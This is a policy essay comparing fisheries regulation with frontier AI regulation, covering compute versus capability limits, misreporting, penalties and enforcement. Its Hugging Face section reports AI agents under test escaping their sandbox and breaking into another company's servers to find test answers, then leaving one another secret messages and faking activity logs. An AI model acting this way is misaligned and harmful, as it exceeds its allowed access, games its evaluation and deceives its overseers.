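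Whether compute or capability is easier to verify depends on whether the developer publishes the model's weights. If it does, anyone with enough chips can test the model, but estimates of its training compute may still depend on the developer's account of how much data it used. If it keeps the weights private, outsiders need its permission to run thorough tests, and compute may be easier to check, through billing records, than capability. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence while public bodies check their claims. They conclude that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. A compute threshold doesn't remove that need, because someone still has to assess the models it identifies.

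These three criteria favour compute, but they concern only how easily people can apply a definition, not whether it picks out dangerous models. A law that covered every AI developer with more than 500 employees, for example, would do well on all three.

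## Misreporting, penalties and moving to weaker jurisdictions

A developer close to a legal limit benefits if its compute total or test score comes out low. For decades, fishing crews have had a similar reason to cheat. Whether officials limit their catch or their days at sea affects both how they cheat and how likely they are to be detected.

### Discards and false labels

Suppose a crew may land 10 tonnes of fish. Half its catch is large fish worth £4,000 a tonne, and half is small fish worth £2,000 a tonne. If the crew lands everything it catches, it earns £30,000. If it throws the small fish back, it can catch 20 tonnes, land the 10 tonnes of large fish and earn £40,000. This practice, called high-grading, pays if catching the extra 10 tonnes costs less than £10,000. The records then show 10 tonnes, but the stock has lost nearly 20. A crew limited by days at sea instead of tonnes landed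 has no such reason to throw away fish it could sell.

Pope explains that the temptation to cheat grows as officials divide a quota into smaller shares. Crews racing for one undivided quota usually do best to land everything they catch. When each boat has its own share, its crew can be selective about which fish it lands and can falsify its own catch figures. Groups of boats may also under-report because they suspect other groups of doing the same. Catch shares can therefore end the race to fish but make catch records less reliable.

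FAO's *Food Loss and Waste in Fish Value Chains* estimates discards at 9.1 million tonnes a year between 2010 and 2014, about a tenth of the world's marine catch, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 16.1 million tonnes. Estimates for earlier years differ even more. UN Atlas of the Oceans' *A global assessment of fisheries bycatch and discards* gives an older FAO figure of 7.3 million tonnes a year for 1992–2001. A later study, reported by SeafoodSource, found that discards peaked at just under 19 million tonnes in 1989 and then fell gradually to about 10 million, which implies a much higher figure for the 1990s.

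Crews also discard damaged or unsellable fish, often legally. The discard totals therefore show how much a count at the dock can miss, but not how much of the discarding is due to quotas.

The EU tried to end discarding with a landing obligation, phased in between 2015 and 2019. Crews must bring ashore nearly all fish of the species under quota and count them against it. This increased the gain from cheating, because a crew that complies uses up quota on small fish and may have to stop fishing when its quota for one species runs out. Nobody has a reliable figure for compliance, since crews discard fish far from any inspector. But recorded landings of undersized fish stayed far below what earlier discard rates implied, which suggests that most crews did not comply.

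Some crews land fish without declaring them. Between 2002 and 2005, Scottish skippers landed undeclared mackerel and herring worth about £63 million in Shetland and Peterhead. They needed help from fish processors, who bought the fish and hid the true weights from inspectors. The fraud lasted for years in a rich country that regularly inspected landings.

Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the largest fishing fleets in the United States, misreported about 780,000 pounds of fish in New England between 2012 and early 2016. He reported cod, sole and other species with tight quotas as haddock or another species with plenty of quota left. Officials normally compare a boat's report with the buyer's, but Rafael also owned the company that bought the fish, so the two false reports matched. He was caught after he described the scheme to undercover tax agents who were posing as buyers for his business.

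Under Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research, an AI company could log a capabilities project as safety research, much as other fish were logged as haddock. An auditor who relied only on the company's logs and project descriptions would be checking one of the company's reports against another.

### How much fish goes unreported

Agnew, Pearce and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing*, reviewed 54 countries and the high seas and estimated that illegal and unreported fishing took 11 to 26 million tonnes a year, worth $10 billion to $23.5 billion. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* puts that at 13–31% of the world's marine catch, and estimates illicit trade in seafood at 8.4 to 15.4 million tonnes a year between 2015 and 2019. The later range depends on an assumption about how much unreported catch enters illegal trade, so comparing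 the two ranges doesn't show whether illegal fishing has fallen.

Agnew and colleagues found significantly more illegal fishing where governance was worse. They estimated that the true catch in West Africa was 40% higher than the reported catch. They did not compare quotas with effort limits, but their result suggests that governance matters a great deal under either.

False catch reports also distort the data that officials use to set the next limit. In the earlier example, a fleet took 10,000 tonnes, a survey showed a 20% fall, and scientists concluded that the stock had been 50,000 tonnes. If the fleet really took 14,000 tonnes, the stock had been 70,000 tonnes. The Faroese fishing industry rejected catch quotas after some fleets misreported their catches, which helped lead to the switch to fishing days.

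### Cheating on an input limit

Boats are harder to hide than fish, but crews can cheat on effort limits too. Pope points out that under a limit on days at sea, a crew can leave nets in the water and go home. The nets keep catching fish while the boat uses up none of its days, so inspectors may have to check gear at sea as well as at the dock.

Bermuda's government owns all the legal spiny lobster traps, leases no more than 300 of them to at most 20 licence holders, and takes them back at the end of each year. The equivalent for AI would be a government that owned the chips and rented them out for training. No proposal for frontier AI goes that far, although requiring large training runs to use licensed data centres would have some of the same effect.

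Intent is also easier for an enforcer to prove under a compute limit, because cheating tends to leave evidence of it. A company that hides a data centre or keeps a second set of logs will find it hard to call this a mistake. Under a capability limit, a company can get a low score simply by testing its model badly, by giving it poor tools or too few attempts. Prosecutors would have to show that the company knew how to run a better test and chose not to. A capability limit is therefore harder to enforce than a compute limit if the company does its own testing, but the gap is smaller if the regulator or an independent evaluator does it.

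### When breaking the rule pays

A firm that cares only about money will break a rule when

gain > probability of punishment × penalty

If it has a one in ten chance of being punished, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter it.

In the Scottish case, suppose half of the £63 million, or about £31.5 million, was profit that the skippers and processors could not have made legally. If they expected a 25% chance of punishment, the penalty would have had to exceed £126 million to deter them. In February 2012, a Glasgow court fined 17 skippers and one processor just under £1 million in total. The full penalty was higher, because courts also confiscated some of the proceeds and dealt with other offenders separately. But if the illegal profit was £31.5 million, a penalty ten times those fines would have left the fraud profitable even if punishment had been certain.

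Rafael lost more, receiving a 46-month prison sentence in 2017 and agreeing two years later to pay about $3 million in civil penalties and leave commercial fishing permanently. Prison and exclusion can deter people who would treat a fine as a business cost, but they can also hurt bystanders. In November 2017, regulators stopped the group of boats that included much of Rafael's fleet from fishing for cod and similar species, so crews who hadn't been accused of anything also lost work. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it ordered a company to withdraw a model that thousands of other businesses relied on.

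### What AI developers stand to lose

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Violations include failing to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in November 2026. At that rate, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, while a single $1 million penalty under SB 53 would equal about ten minutes of revenue. If a regulator had a 20% chance of proving a breach, the EU fine would deter breaches worth less than $300 million to the company, and the SB 53 penalty would deter only those worth less than $200,000.

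California's penalty may still be large enough to enforce what the law now requires. A company saves little by not publishing a report, and it would have to explain the omission to customers and the press. But a company that secretly exceeded a compute cap might gain a lead over its competitors worth billions. A legislature that turned a threshold into a cap without raising the penalties would repeat the Scottish mistake.

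Penalties also apply only to conduct the law covers. According to Steptoe's summary of SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone would not meet that part of the definition.

### The enforcement record so far

No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of the four frontier AI laws by early December 2026. In February, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law in releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

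The hack of Hugging Face in July brought a stronger response, but mostly under older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. Californian courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, which could make the total far larger.

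Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Such an order could matter more than the penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

If the allegation about the 80 incidents is true, investigators with a subpoena learned of about three times as many as the public did. Observers' records and skippers' logbooks differed in a similar way in the Australian trawl fishery. The gap at OpenAI would show how little a regulator might learn from voluntary disclosure, but it wouldn't prove that the company broke a reporting rule, because OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to publish every incident.

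Since 2 August, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

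By December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The cases may depend on whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because the Act exempts research and both occurred during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers those risks. If they are right, a developer could face EU duties for a model it sells but none for a more dangerous one it is still testing.

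The EU also has few staff for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In the formula above, the EU's penalty is large, but the probability of punishment depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

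### Informants and auditors

Employees can raise that probability. A fishing boat may have a crew of five, all paid from the catch, while dozens or hundreds of people may know about a frontier training run. SB 53 protects some of them if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. Steptoe notes that large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and that an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee makes an initial case, the company must prove it did not retaliate.

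The protection has gaps. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An employee who suspects that a compute total is false may also struggle to show that the error endangers anyone. A law that relied on compute totals would need to protect people who expose false figures, even if they can't show a danger. The EU has opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers.

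Outside auditors could check figures that employees never see in full. In 2026 California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that together create a register of certified independent auditors and a commission on AI standards, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. The register must be fully operating by 1 January 2029, but neither law yet requires an audit of any model. Illinois will require audits a year before the register's deadline, so its first auditors will start work without California's certification system.

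The federal government has moved faster, but its agreement with AI companies is not legally binding. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors should apply.

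The accord is voluntary and sets no fine for a company that misses a deadline, but a broken promise could still have legal consequences. As part of its case against OpenAI, California alleges that the company's public assurances about safety were deceptive. A company that advertised an audit it never held might face a similar claim. This risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

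An auditor may also hesitate to report bad news about the developer that chooses and pays it. Illinois's ban on financial ties between auditors and developers would have ruled out an arrangement like Rafael's, but the developer still pays the audit fee. A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from an industry levy.

### Flags of convenience and access to markets

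On the high seas, a fishing boat is mainly under the authority of the country whose flag it flies. Pope notes that the UN Fish Stocks Agreement requires that country to control its boats through licences or permits. Some countries register foreign-owned boats for a fee and do little to supervise them, and owners who want weak supervision choose these "flags of convenience".

Other governments have responded by restricting where boats can land and sell their fish. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, countries can refuse port entry to boats they suspect of illegal fishing. Since 2010, the EU has required a certificate from the flag country for most imports of wild-caught fish, and it can ban imports from countries that don't control their fleets. Such bans work best against countries that need the market. The EU banned fish from Belize and Cambodia in 2014. Belize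 tightened its controls and regained access within the year, while Cambodia did not.

The AI Act uses the same approach. It covers developers outside the EU if they supply models there, and the AI Office can restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to a country with no AI law would still have to comply to keep its European customers. The disclosure requirements in New York and Illinois also depend on where a company does business.

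Fish are worth little until someone lands and sells them, but a company can profit from a model it never sells. It could train one in a country with weak rules, use it there for research, and sell only the products of that research in Europe. Controls on market access would not stop this. Belfield's proposed ban on exporting chips to countries without a certified regime might stop it, because the ban applies before training, much as a port can refuse fuel to a suspect boat. For the same reason, a government can enforce an input limit abroad more easily than a capability limit, at least while a few countries control the supply of chips.

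A regulator can watch a handful of frontier developers much more closely than thousands of boats, because the developers have known offices, large electricity bills and thousands of employees. But a violation by one developer also matters more than a violation by one boat. If 50 boats out of 1,000 secretly double their catch, the fleet takes about 5% too much. If one of five developers secretly breaks a cap meant to slow the frontier, the frontier may advance almost as fast as without the cap.

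Releasing a model's weights removes most of these advantages. An inspector can stop a shipment of fish at a port, but people can copy weights across borders in hours and run them on their own machines. The EU can fine the company that published the weights if the company has revenue or assets within reach, but it can't make anyone else delete their copy. Someone who uses a copy for a cyberattack also needs no access to the European market.

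## When the harm occurs and which quantity is uncertain

A limit can fail even when everyone obeys it if officials misjudged the size of the stock when setting a catch quota, or catchability when setting an effort control. In the earlier example, officials believe the stock is 100,000 tonnes and want the fleet to take 20% of it, so they can either set a quota of 20,000 tonnes or allow 2,000 boat-days.

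| True situation | Share taken under the quota | Share taken under the effort control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are right | 20% | 20% |
| The stock is 60,000 tonnes | 33% | 20% |
| The stock is 140,000 tonnes | 14% | 20% |
| Catchability is 25% higher | 20% | 25% |
| The stock is 60,000 tonnes and catchability is 25% higher | 33% | 25% |

Overestimating the stock does more harm than underestimating it by the same amount. If the stock is equally likely to be 60,000 or 140,000 tonnes, officials who assume 100,000 are right on average, but a quota they set to take 20% of the fish will take an average of 24%.

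The error also grows if nobody revises the quota. Suppose the fish left after each season increase by 25% before the next. A stock of 100,000 tonnes then holds steady, because the 80,000 tonnes left after fishing grow back to 100,000. A stock of 60,000 tonnes under the same quota falls to 50,000 after one year and to less than 2,400 after four, because the fleet takes a larger share each year. Under the effort control, it would stay at 60,000. If catchability is 25% higher than assumed, the effort control takes 25% of the stock each year instead of 20%, and a stock of 100,000 tonnes shrinks by about 6% a year.

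The two errors can also occur together. Scientists without a survey may infer the size of the stock from how much each boat catches in a day. If boats catch 10 tonnes a day and scientists assume a catchability of 0.0001, they will estimate the stock at 100,000 tonnes. But if catchability is really 25% higher, there are only 80,000 tonnes, and the fleet takes 20,000 tonnes, or 25% of the stock, under either rule. A quota therefore protects the stock from better gear only if officials have an estimate that doesn't depend on the fleet's own catch rates.

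### Why economists disagree about landing fees

A regulator can also charge a fee for each fish landed. Weitzman (2002), in *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks*, found that the fee did better than a quota when officials must set either one before they know how many young fish will join the stock.

To see why, suppose a day's fishing costs £8,000, fish sell for £3,000 a tonne, and the fee is £2,000 a tonne. A crew keeps £1,000 a tonne, so it needs to catch at least 8 tonnes a day to cover its costs. With a catchability of 0.0001, the daily catch falls below 8 tonnes once fewer than 80,000 tonnes of fish remain. Crews stop at that point whether the season began with 100,000 tonnes or 120,000, and they stay in port if it began with 60,000, so the regulator can protect the breeding stock without knowing its size.

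The fee works much less well when other numbers are wrong. If better gear raises catchability by 25%, crews can profitably fish until only 64,000 tonnes remain. If the price rises to £4,000, they continue until only 40,000 tonnes remain. The fee also depends on fish becoming harder to catch as they become scarcer. That may not happen with species such as herring, which gather in dense schools that boats can find even when few fish are left.

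In *Landing Fees versus Fish Quotas*, Hannesson and Kennedy (2005) simulated a fishery with random growth and compared the yearly profit under fees and quotas that aimed to leave the same number of fish. Like Weitzman, they found that fees did better when the main problem was an unpredictable stock that officials could measure only imprecisely. But quotas could do better when the availability of fish or their price was uncertain. Neither study compared quotas with effort controls, but together they support avoiding a limit that depends on the number officials know least well.

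### Which error AI resembles

AI has no equivalent of a fish stock for officials to misjudge. The main uncertainty in AI is the pace of algorithmic progress, which resembles uncertainty about catchability. On theory alone, a capability limit should therefore work better than a compute cap.

This conclusion assumes that officials can measure the output. They can weigh a catch, but a capability test can miss much of what a model can do. METR estimates that models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, so a test that understated a model's time horizon by half would leave the regulator 3.6 months behind. A compute threshold left unrevised for a year would be at most a year behind, which corresponds to a tenfold error in time horizon. By this measure, a capability test can be quite inaccurate and still mislead officials less than an old compute threshold. But the test has to measure the right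 ability directly. If officials infer that ability from training compute, better algorithms will mislead them under either rule, just as better gear misled the scientists who relied on daily catches.

People may also fail to carry out a limit as written. Jensen and Vestergaard (2007) describe fisheries models that combine natural variation in the stock's growth, errors in measuring the stock and inaccurate implementation of quotas. AI has no clear equivalent of natural variation, but it does have measurement and implementation errors, and these can compound. If a test understates a capability by half and a company then exceeds the limit by half on that test, the true capability is three times what officials intended.

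If the catch corresponds to harm rather than capability, a capability limit also has an uncertain catchability, because the same model can do very different amounts of harm depending on its safeguards and who uses it. Even a perfect test of hacking ability would not show whether a model would attack someone, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face hack

A fish stock shrinks as soon as a crew hauls in its catch, and an inspector can weigh the fish within days. A dangerous AI model may do no harm until months after a company trains it, or it may do harm before the company finishes testing it.

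In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and it ran them on an isolated system meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they reasoned that it might be storing the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test system or attack another company, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains.

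The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, dates the intrusion to 9–13 July and reports 17,600 hacking actions. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public. OpenAI had not yet released another, which it described as "even more capable".

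OpenAI later let METR and other outside researchers investigate. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded.

### Why California did not require a report

At the August hearing, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It is unclear from Mission Local's account which part of the law he meant, and there are two competing explanations.

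KQED attributes the gap to the law's definition of an incident. McCandlish of Anthropic attributes it to the compute threshold, according to IT之家.

The definition is enough to explain most of it, because a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the hack, or damage on the scale the law calls catastrophic.

Deception that a model uses to get around its developer's controls can also count as an incident, even if nobody is injured, as KPMG (2026) notes. This part of the definition is harder to rule out, because the outside investigators found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text of SB 53 excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed this one to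 measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The deception would still count only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute.

McCandlish's explanation is harder to check because Anthropic cannot see how much compute OpenAI used. SB 53 covers only incidents involving frontier models, so a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would fall outside the definition whatever it did. Scott Wiener, who sponsored both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. That bill used the same 10^26 figure, so if he is right, compute may not have been the obstacle. But he also refers to several ways the state could have triggered the bill.

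Both explanations could be correct, because the law requires a report only if an incident meets every condition. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not have required a report if the harm was too small to count, nor would broadening the definition of an incident if the models were below the threshold. The Governor of California's summary of the state's November review recommends more incident reporting but no change to the compute threshold.

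### Harm before release

The hack happened during a test of the ability that a capability limit would measure. Fisheries scientists rarely have to worry that measurement will cause the harm a limit is meant to prevent, because a research ship that tows a net to estimate a cod stock kills a negligible share of the fish. An AI developer that wants to know whether a model can attack well-protected systems has to let it try, and a mistake in the test becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

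Someone therefore has to decide how securely to isolate a model before anyone knows what it can do. Planned training compute and the test results of the developer's previous model are both available early enough to help with that decision. The test results may be a better guide when new methods have made compute less informative. A rule that starts at deployment comes too late to help, and California's proposed power to shut down a dangerous system could too. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain the system. But Hugging Face had ended the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

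Meta has disclosed similar incidents, in which its systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. According to the California State Assembly, Anthropic reviewed its past hacking tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet through a badly configured test system and gained unauthorised access to other organisations. A company may thus learn of the harm only when it reviews its records. The disclosures don't show how common such incidents are, since a company that has disclosed none may have had none, failed to notice them or kept them quiet.

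In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could release its strongest models safely, and some staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Axios was reporting what insiders said, so "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But the Hugging Face hack had already involved a model the public couldn't use.

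A strict limit on deployment could widen this gap. It reduces what a company can earn by releasing a capable model but leaves the model just as useful for the company's own research. Suppose a company normally uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a new rule extends this to nine. At METR's rate of progress, the time horizon of the best internal model would rise from about 1.8 to 5.7 times that of the best public model. Customers would be safer from the newest models, but the company would do more of its research with systems that few outsiders had examined.

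### Harm that nobody can undo

A fisheries regulator can usually correct a mistake. If the fleet in the example takes 30,000 tonnes one year and 10,000 the next, the stock ends up at about 97,000 tonnes, almost where it started. If the stock has fallen to 60,000 tonnes, closing the fishery for three years brings it back above 100,000. The same recovery takes 17 years if the stock has fallen to 2,400 tonnes, and may take longer in practice, because a badly depleted stock doesn't always grow at its old rate. Some species never return, but catches often fall for years first, which gives regulators time to act.

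By contrast, nobody can recall a model's weights after a developer has published them, so a new limit will not remove models that are already public. Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can already download and modify countless models, many developed overseas.

When a decision can't be reversed, it is worth gathering more information beforehand. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model is too dangerous to publish, and three more months of testing would reveal the danger, if it exists, 80% of the time. Waiting then has an 8% chance of preventing the harm, so it is worthwhile if the harm would be more than 12.5 times as large as the benefit people lose by waiting. If the company keeps the weights and could withdraw the model within a month of noticing a problem, the possible harm is smaller, so waiting is less valuable. Waiting also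 achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

A single event can also matter much more in AI than in a fishery, where one boat's catch is a small part of the total. SB 53 reflects this. Every tonne caught counts toward a fishing quota, but the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident. A thousand separate cyberattacks that each caused $10 million in damage would total $10 billion, yet none would meet the law's $1 billion threshold.

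This weakens the case for limiting a total. Suppose developers train 20 frontier models in a year. One has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the other 19 have a 0.5% chance each, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. Stopping the most dangerous model would reduce it to about 9%, and so would cancelling ten of the 20 at random. A capability limit could therefore reduce the risk as much as halving the number of models would, but only if tests identified the most dangerous one. A regulator without good tests might still have to limit the total.

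Rare disasters also give a regulator little evidence about whether a limit is working. Fisheries regulators get catch figures throughout the season and often a new survey every year. If the chance of an AI disaster is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance of ten years without one. If it is 5% a year, there is still a 60% chance, so ten years without a disaster would barely help officials tell a fairly safe policy from one five times as dangerous.

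Officials can learn faster if developers report incidents that could have been much worse. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as the state's lawsuit alleges, officials could use those cases to learn which precautions fail most often, long before a disaster happens.

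## Rules that combine compute triggers with capability tests

A government can limit both compute and capabilities. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter and capability tests to decide what follows. The main American proposals of 2026 mix several kinds of rule, as do fisheries regulators. When rules are combined, two limits can apply at the same time, or one rule can determine whether the other applies.

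### Fishing under two limits

*An Evaluation of Harvest Control Methods for Fishery Management* (Liu, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) assesses eight ways of controlling a fishery, from catch limits to gear restrictions, against aims such as protecting the breeding stock, reducing bycatch and keeping crews safe. No method achieved every aim, and few achieved more than two or three. Most fisheries use several methods, although some in poorer countries have only a size limit or a simple gear rule.

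A second rule often fills a gap that the first one left. When Maine limited the number of traps each lobster fisher could set, the largest operators had to cut back, but smaller ones added traps, and the total rose. Fishers then lobbied for a limit on how many people could enter the fishery.

A fleet subject to both a catch quota and an effort limit must stop at whichever it reaches first. In the earlier example, officials believe the stock is 100,000 tonnes and set a quota of 20,000 tonnes and a limit of 2,000 boat-days. If the stock is actually only 60,000 tonnes, the fleet runs out of days first and takes 20% of the stock, instead of the 33% that the quota alone would allow. If catchability is 25% higher than officials think, the fleet reaches the quota first and takes 20%, instead of the 25% that the effort limit alone would allow. Each limit therefore protects the stock when the other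 is wrong, but if both errors occur together, the fleet takes 25%.

This protection reduces the catch when fish are plentiful. With 140,000 tonnes in the sea, 2,000 boat-days would yield 28,000 tonnes, but the quota stops the fleet at 20,000. If the stock is equally likely to be 60,000, 100,000 or 140,000 tonnes, the allowed catch that year averages 20,000 tonnes under either limit alone and about 17,300 tonnes, or 13% less, under both.

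The EU's cod plan combined quotas with limits on days at sea in a fishery where crews catch several species at once. Suppose a boat catches one tonne of cod and three of haddock a day, has a cod quota of 50 tonnes and plenty of haddock quota, and wants to fish for 120 days. Under the quota alone, it lands 50 tonnes of cod and throws away another 70. A limit of 80 days reduces the discarded cod to 30 tonnes, but the crew loses 120 tonnes of haddock that it could have landed legally. Officials also have to track both landings and days at sea.

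The EU let governments give fishing days back to boats with more selective nets. Suppose a boat kills one tonne of cod a day with its old net, and its limit has been cut from 120 days to 80. If a new net lets half the cod escape, the boat can fish all 120 days, kill only 60 tonnes of cod and keep all its haddock. If the net lets only a fifth escape, the boat kills 96 tonnes, more than the 80 tonnes it would have killed with the old net in 80 days. The exemption therefore helps cod only if officials know how well the net works.

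Liu and colleagues describe several combinations of rules that worked well. The pollock fishery in the eastern Bering Sea has relatively little bycatch, which they attribute to gear restrictions on top of catch limits. Australia's northern prawn fishery limits fishing days and the type and amount of gear each boat can use, partly because nobody knows exactly how much fishing mortality a given amount of effort causes.

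In New England, regulators tried to rebuild cod with catch limits, gear restrictions, size limits, limits on each trip's landings and closed areas, with little success. Liu and colleagues blame a "band-aid" approach, in which officials keep adding rules in response to the latest problem. They recommend combining rules strategically instead. This advice is hard to test, because it is easier to call a combination strategic after it has worked. Their review collects individual cases and doesn't compare fisheries that have several rules with similar ones that have a single rule, so it is good evidence about what a second rule can add, but not about how often it does.

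### How the stages would work for AI

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations under a law with a threshold of 10^26. The company notifies the regulator before it starts and protects the weights during training. Evaluators then test the model. If they find no dangerous ability, the company publishes a report and releases the model. If the model can attack well-protected systems, the company has to restrict access and monitor accounts, and it might have to withhold an even more capable model. After release, rules on use determine who can use the hacking abilities and what a hospital or employer must do before relying on the model's answers.

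Compute could also determine when to test. If evaluators tested a model each time its total training compute tripled, a run that grew from 10^25 to 10^27 operations would need about four rounds of tests. This schedule would miss sudden gains from small amounts of reinforcement learning, so evaluators would also need to test after that stage.

In this design, regulators test only models above the compute threshold, whereas a fishing fleet faces its catch quota and its limit on days at sea at the same time. If 80% of dangerous models are above the threshold and the tests detect 80% of those, regulators find only 64% of dangerous models. Even perfect tests could not raise that above 80%, because nobody would test the models below the threshold. The evidence that two fishing limits compensate for each other's errors therefore doesn't apply to a compute filter followed by a test.

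Lawmakers can fix part of this by adding other ways to bring a model under the law, such as the EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold. If such a trigger caught half the dangerous models that the threshold missed, evaluators would test 90% of all dangerous models and recognise 72%. A use rule adds a further check if it applies to every model, including untested ones.

### Triggers based on the developer

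A law's coverage can also depend on the company's finances. Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would combine thresholds for computing power, computing cost, test performance, annual revenue, and research and development. Start-ups and very small companies would be exempt, based on either their revenue or their total research spending.

A spending trigger has some advantages over a compute trigger. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a model needs, but a company that spends billions a year on AI research is probably near the frontier whatever methods it uses. A trigger based only on spending would also cover all of such a company's models, including those that McCandlish said Anthropic had trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Officials wouldn't need to settle whether discarded runs or synthetic data count towards a model's compute total. Accountants already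 check companies' revenue, and they could check research spending if the law defined it carefully.

The main objection is that a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small company with very good methods may build a dangerous model, while a large one may spend heavily on mediocre ones. Revenue is especially unreliable because investors can fund a laboratory for years before it sells anything. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded a company that planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence.

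Revenue figures also arrive late. Under California's law, a developer that earned $40 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until 2028, when its models could be far more capable.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small start-ups. Its later *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) explains that the legislature raised this to $500 million to address opposition. The legislature also excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The final law therefore had fewer ways to catch a dangerous model that its compute threshold missed, and no quick way to change the compute threshold.

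### The federal bills

The federal FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says that the draft, released in June, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that the draft's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer largely matched those in the state laws, but that it allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day. OpenAI's revenue was about $137 million a day in November, so the maximum penalty would have been less than 1% of that.

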